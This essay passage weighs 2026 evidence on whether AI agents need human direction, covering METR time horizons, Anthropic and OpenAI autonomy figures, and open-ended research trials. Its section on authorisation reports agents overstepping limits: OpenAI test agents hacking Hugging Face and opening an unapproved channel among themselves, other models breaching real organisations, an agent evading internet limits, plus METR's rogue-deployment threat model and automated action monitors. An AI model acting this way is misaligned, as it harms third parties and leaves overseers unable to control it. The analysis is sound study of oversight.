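Premise 4 is that a system that cannot set and judge its own aims needs human direction. As a claim about present systems, it can be compared with the evidence up to December 2026. The best evidence would come from trials in which people withhold one of the five contributions, but such trials are rare. AI companies mostly publish records of how their own staff work with agents. These records show how much direction people give, which may be more or less than the systems need.

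Most of the detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the systems they describe. The main outside source is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and investigates their risks.

### Choosing the goal

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Because human direction is part of the definition, meeting it can't show whether the system could work without that direction. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

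By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person there. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up very little of it.

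OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, and decisions are short, so a small share doesn't show that agents decide very little. "Drop this idea and test the other one" takes about ten tokens, while the code for the test may take many thousands. The director of a human laboratory probably writes a small share of the lab's output too.

Anthropic published a different measure in the same month, based on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in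 February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A builder who puts up a house from a client's sketch, with occasional visits from the client, "leads" the work in this sense, even though the client decided to have a house. Claude could likewise lead all of Anthropic's research at AL4 while people chose every goal, so the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is mainly evidence about formulating problems and steering work. Only AL5 would include identifying the problem in the first place.

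The ratings are also open to doubt. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that its own models did the rating. Those records don't include what a researcher told a colleague over lunch, so the models may have underestimated how much people contributed. Outsiders could check this by interviewing the people who worked on a random sample of the tasks and then rating those tasks again.

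Neither company's figures come from a trial in which agents set the priorities. People may still set them because the agents would do it badly, or because they don't want to hand over that decision.

### Formulating the problem

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat thinks people do most of the hard work before the machine starts. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and argues that it prevents current models from being generally intelligent.

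Roitblat uses Herbert Simon's notion of a well-structured problem, which has a defined set of possible states, a set of permitted moves between them, and a definite test for a solution. Chess is well structured, but protecting Venice from the effects of climate change isn't, because someone first has to decide whether to raise the city, build flood barriers or concentrate on reducing carbon in the atmosphere, and there may never be a definitive test of whether the choice was right. He says that when AI succeeds on a problem like this, a person has usually simplified it into a well-structured one and left the machine only a calculation to do.

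Roitblat gives an example from medicine. A 2024 study by Goh and colleagues compared doctors' diagnoses with the "standalone" performance of a language model. The researchers had spent a long time improving the model's instructions, whereas doctors with access to the model wrote their own in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study compared good instructions with hasty ones, and that the extra intelligence came from whoever wrote the good ones.

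Another of Roitblat's examples is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corner squares cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement, of which there are more than 12 million on an uncut board. But each domino must cover one black square and one red square, and opposite corners are the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other and can't be covered. Roitblat calls this an insight problem because no sequence of small improvements leads to the answer. He wrote that current models can repeat insights people have published but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

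That prediction looks wrong after October 2026, when OpenAI's manuscripts included a Lean-certified proof built around a code that was new to experts. Roitblat had predicted that models would fail at such problems, so a success counts against the prediction whatever method the model used. He could still say that the model found the code by some method other than insight, because, as he correctly argues, success on a problem doesn't show how a system solved it.

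His general argument relies on a list of 17 things that people contribute, such as the training data, the number of layers in the network and the prompt. He credits the machine with only one contribution, adjusting its numbers during training. Most of the 17 are part of building the system. Parents and teachers likewise contribute a great deal to an accountant's abilities, but they don't direct her work. He also leaves out everything a trained model does when someone gives it a problem.

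A few items on the list do count as direction, including the choice of problem and the prompt. Roitblat has a good point here, because the Navier–Stokes problem came with an official statement that experts had written a quarter of a century earlier, and few questions in business or politics come with one. The best sign that models need less of this help is Anthropic's AL4 category, in which a high-level prompt is enough for most of a task. Another possible sign is the unconfirmed suspicion that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in its 722 manuscripts. Both concern research in which a computer can check much of the work.

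### Steering the work

METR has the best-known independent measure of how far models can get without steering. It gives a model a task, leaves it to work, scores the result, and estimates how long the task would take a skilled person. The model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes to do a two-hour task, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

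To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, since 1 / (1 + 3/12) = 0.8. For 99 per cent success, the tasks have to be about seven minutes long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 per cent horizon, which METR also publishes, the more useful figure for deciding what to hand to an agent without review. For work in which one failure in five would be expensive, even that is too generous.

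The 50 per cent horizon grew from under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to over three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures come from METR's table of January 2026, before a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers higher values unreliable with the tasks it had.

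The test has too few tasks that strong models fail. According to Metavert, the version METR introduced in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks in the test, so the estimate of that length depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, likewise reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

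METR's tasks also make it easier for a model to work without direction. Most are software tasks with clear criteria for success, so someone has already formulated the problem and set up a way to check the result before the model starts. The horizon measures how well a model does without steering after people have done that work.

In ordinary work, people steer AI systems much more. OpenAI examined its researchers' sessions with coding agents over roughly the first half of 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

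The figure does not clearly support that conclusion. A researcher who interrupts an agent may be rescuing it from a hopeless approach, but she may also have changed her mind about what she wants, or stepped in when the agent would have found its own mistake. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the sessions and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The figure is also an average over several months in which the agents improved. A better test would be to tell researchers, in a random half of their sessions, not to intervene until the agent had finished. The drop in the success rate compared with the other half would measure how much the agents needed the help.

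How much people direct AI systems also varies from person to person. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people seem comfortable running many agents, and that most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. Part of the difference must come from the kind of work people do, but some of it may be habit.

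About 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, with very little human direction. If they had all run at once, the one engineer overseeing them would have had less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. But a port is a favourable case because the new version is supposed to behave like the old one. Agents can settle thousands of small questions by checking the old program instead of asking the engineer. An engineer who wanted 50 workflows to invent a new product would probably be interrupted more often.

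### Checking the result

Agents do much worse when nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced a similar outcome.

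Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's work on their own question. It would help to know how often these researchers would reject the work of a good doctoral student. But the study is independent of the companies, and it separates two abilities that the companies' figures tend to combine. The agents could run the research, but they couldn't tell that their work wasn't good enough, or at least couldn't fix it.

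The automated alignment researchers of August 2026 had an advantage over those agents because they worked towards fixed targets. They were AI agents that researched how to make AI systems behave as people intend. With a fixed target, an agent can try something, see whether the score improves and try again, much as DeepSeek's model did in training. Nobody has to decide whether each attempt is interesting. But somebody chose the target, and a person still has to judge whether a high score means progress on the research problem.

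People sometimes disagree about what an AI system contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article from that month, reports that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

The enzyme system may be real and important whoever is right, but the dispute matters a great deal for premise 4. If the group's findings guided Claude, people had already done much to formulate the problem and steer towards an answer, and their help isn't visible in the finished result. If Claude would have reached the same conclusion without the findings, the case is much better evidence of autonomy. Rerunning the work without the findings in the input might settle this, provided they weren't also in the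 model's training data.

Checking is becoming a larger part of people's work, even where AI writes most of the product. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and it gives the company a strong reason to have machines review code too, whether or not they are good enough at it.

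### Authorising the action

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

METR published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

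If that is right, the agents don't seem to have had a final goal of their own. People had given them a test, and they pursued a subgoal that would presumably help them do well in it. The bakery's agent also pursued a subgoal when it opened an account that the owner hadn't mentioned, but the consequences here were far worse. Motives are also hard to establish from records, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as it was when Claude explained how it had added two numbers.

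There were other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. That month the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

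Well before July, METR had examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The July agents did part of this when they set up a communication channel that OpenAI had not approved.

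The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised behaviour in a simulation, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more inclined to exceed its instructions, or it may have been better at finishing attacks that both models started, but the result is equally bad either way for anyone relying on the instructions.

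These cases show that an AI system can need human direction, in the sense that it does worse without it, and still do things people have not authorised. The July agents needed people to give them a goal, a test and computers to run on, but they still went outside the test.

Roitblat equates dependence with control when he writes that models this dependent on people "cannot escape control". His argument shows at most that such models depend on people for some things. To conclude that people control them, he would need to show that people can withdraw this help in time and will know when to do so. In July, OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack had ended.

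People also approve fewer individual actions themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. These are the company's own figures. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything bad or that the monitor let too much through.

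People still make the major decisions about training and releasing AI models. After finding out about the July attack, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, not that it got stuck without human direction.

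### Which kinds of direction are shrinking

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the overall trend. It covers 12 August to 29 October and estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on its own models. According to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

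Most of this speed-up still came from AI working as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not the main source of progress, although METR saw signs that they would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly writes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, according to METR, AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

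The assessment's conclusions are independent, but its evidence is much less so, because Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public can't check the result. The index behind the estimate is also based on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved at other tasks.

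Employees' own estimates were much more dramatic. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a company whose staff are 12 times as productive but whose models improve only twice as fast must be limited by something else, possibly computing power, human decisions, or both.

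A faster pace of AI research doesn't show which of the five contributions people have stopped making, though some people expect the remaining human part to disappear quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. The Decoder describes a scenario in which 100 people use AI to do the work of 10,000 or more but still set the direction, and Anthropic sees itself on that path.

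Of the five contributions, the need for steering is shrinking most clearly. METR's time horizons and the share of work that Claude "leads" both support this, and METR's figures don't depend on the companies' own ratings. OpenAI's record of interventions shows that steering is still common on real tasks, but it gives no sign of a limit that better models could not pass. The need to formulate problems is shrinking too, at least in software and mathematics, where people can now get useful results from shorter, vaguer descriptions.

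People need to do less checking only where a program can do it for them, as Lean does for proofs. The rejected projects suggest that open-ended research still needs expert judgement, and more machine output means people have to supply more of it. This is the best current support for premise 4, but it is weaker than it looks, because the agents may fall short because they judge research poorly, not because they lack final goals.

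There is no good evidence that people are handing the choice of goals to AI systems. But there is hardly any evidence about how badly the systems would do if they chose their own goals, so companies' practice of setting the goals can't show that the systems need human direction.

Machines now grant most small permissions, at least at Anthropic, because no staff could read a billion decisions a month. But the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems kept working after they had departed from their instructions, gave people stronger reasons to keep granting the large ones themselves. Those reasons support the claim that people *ought* to direct AI systems.
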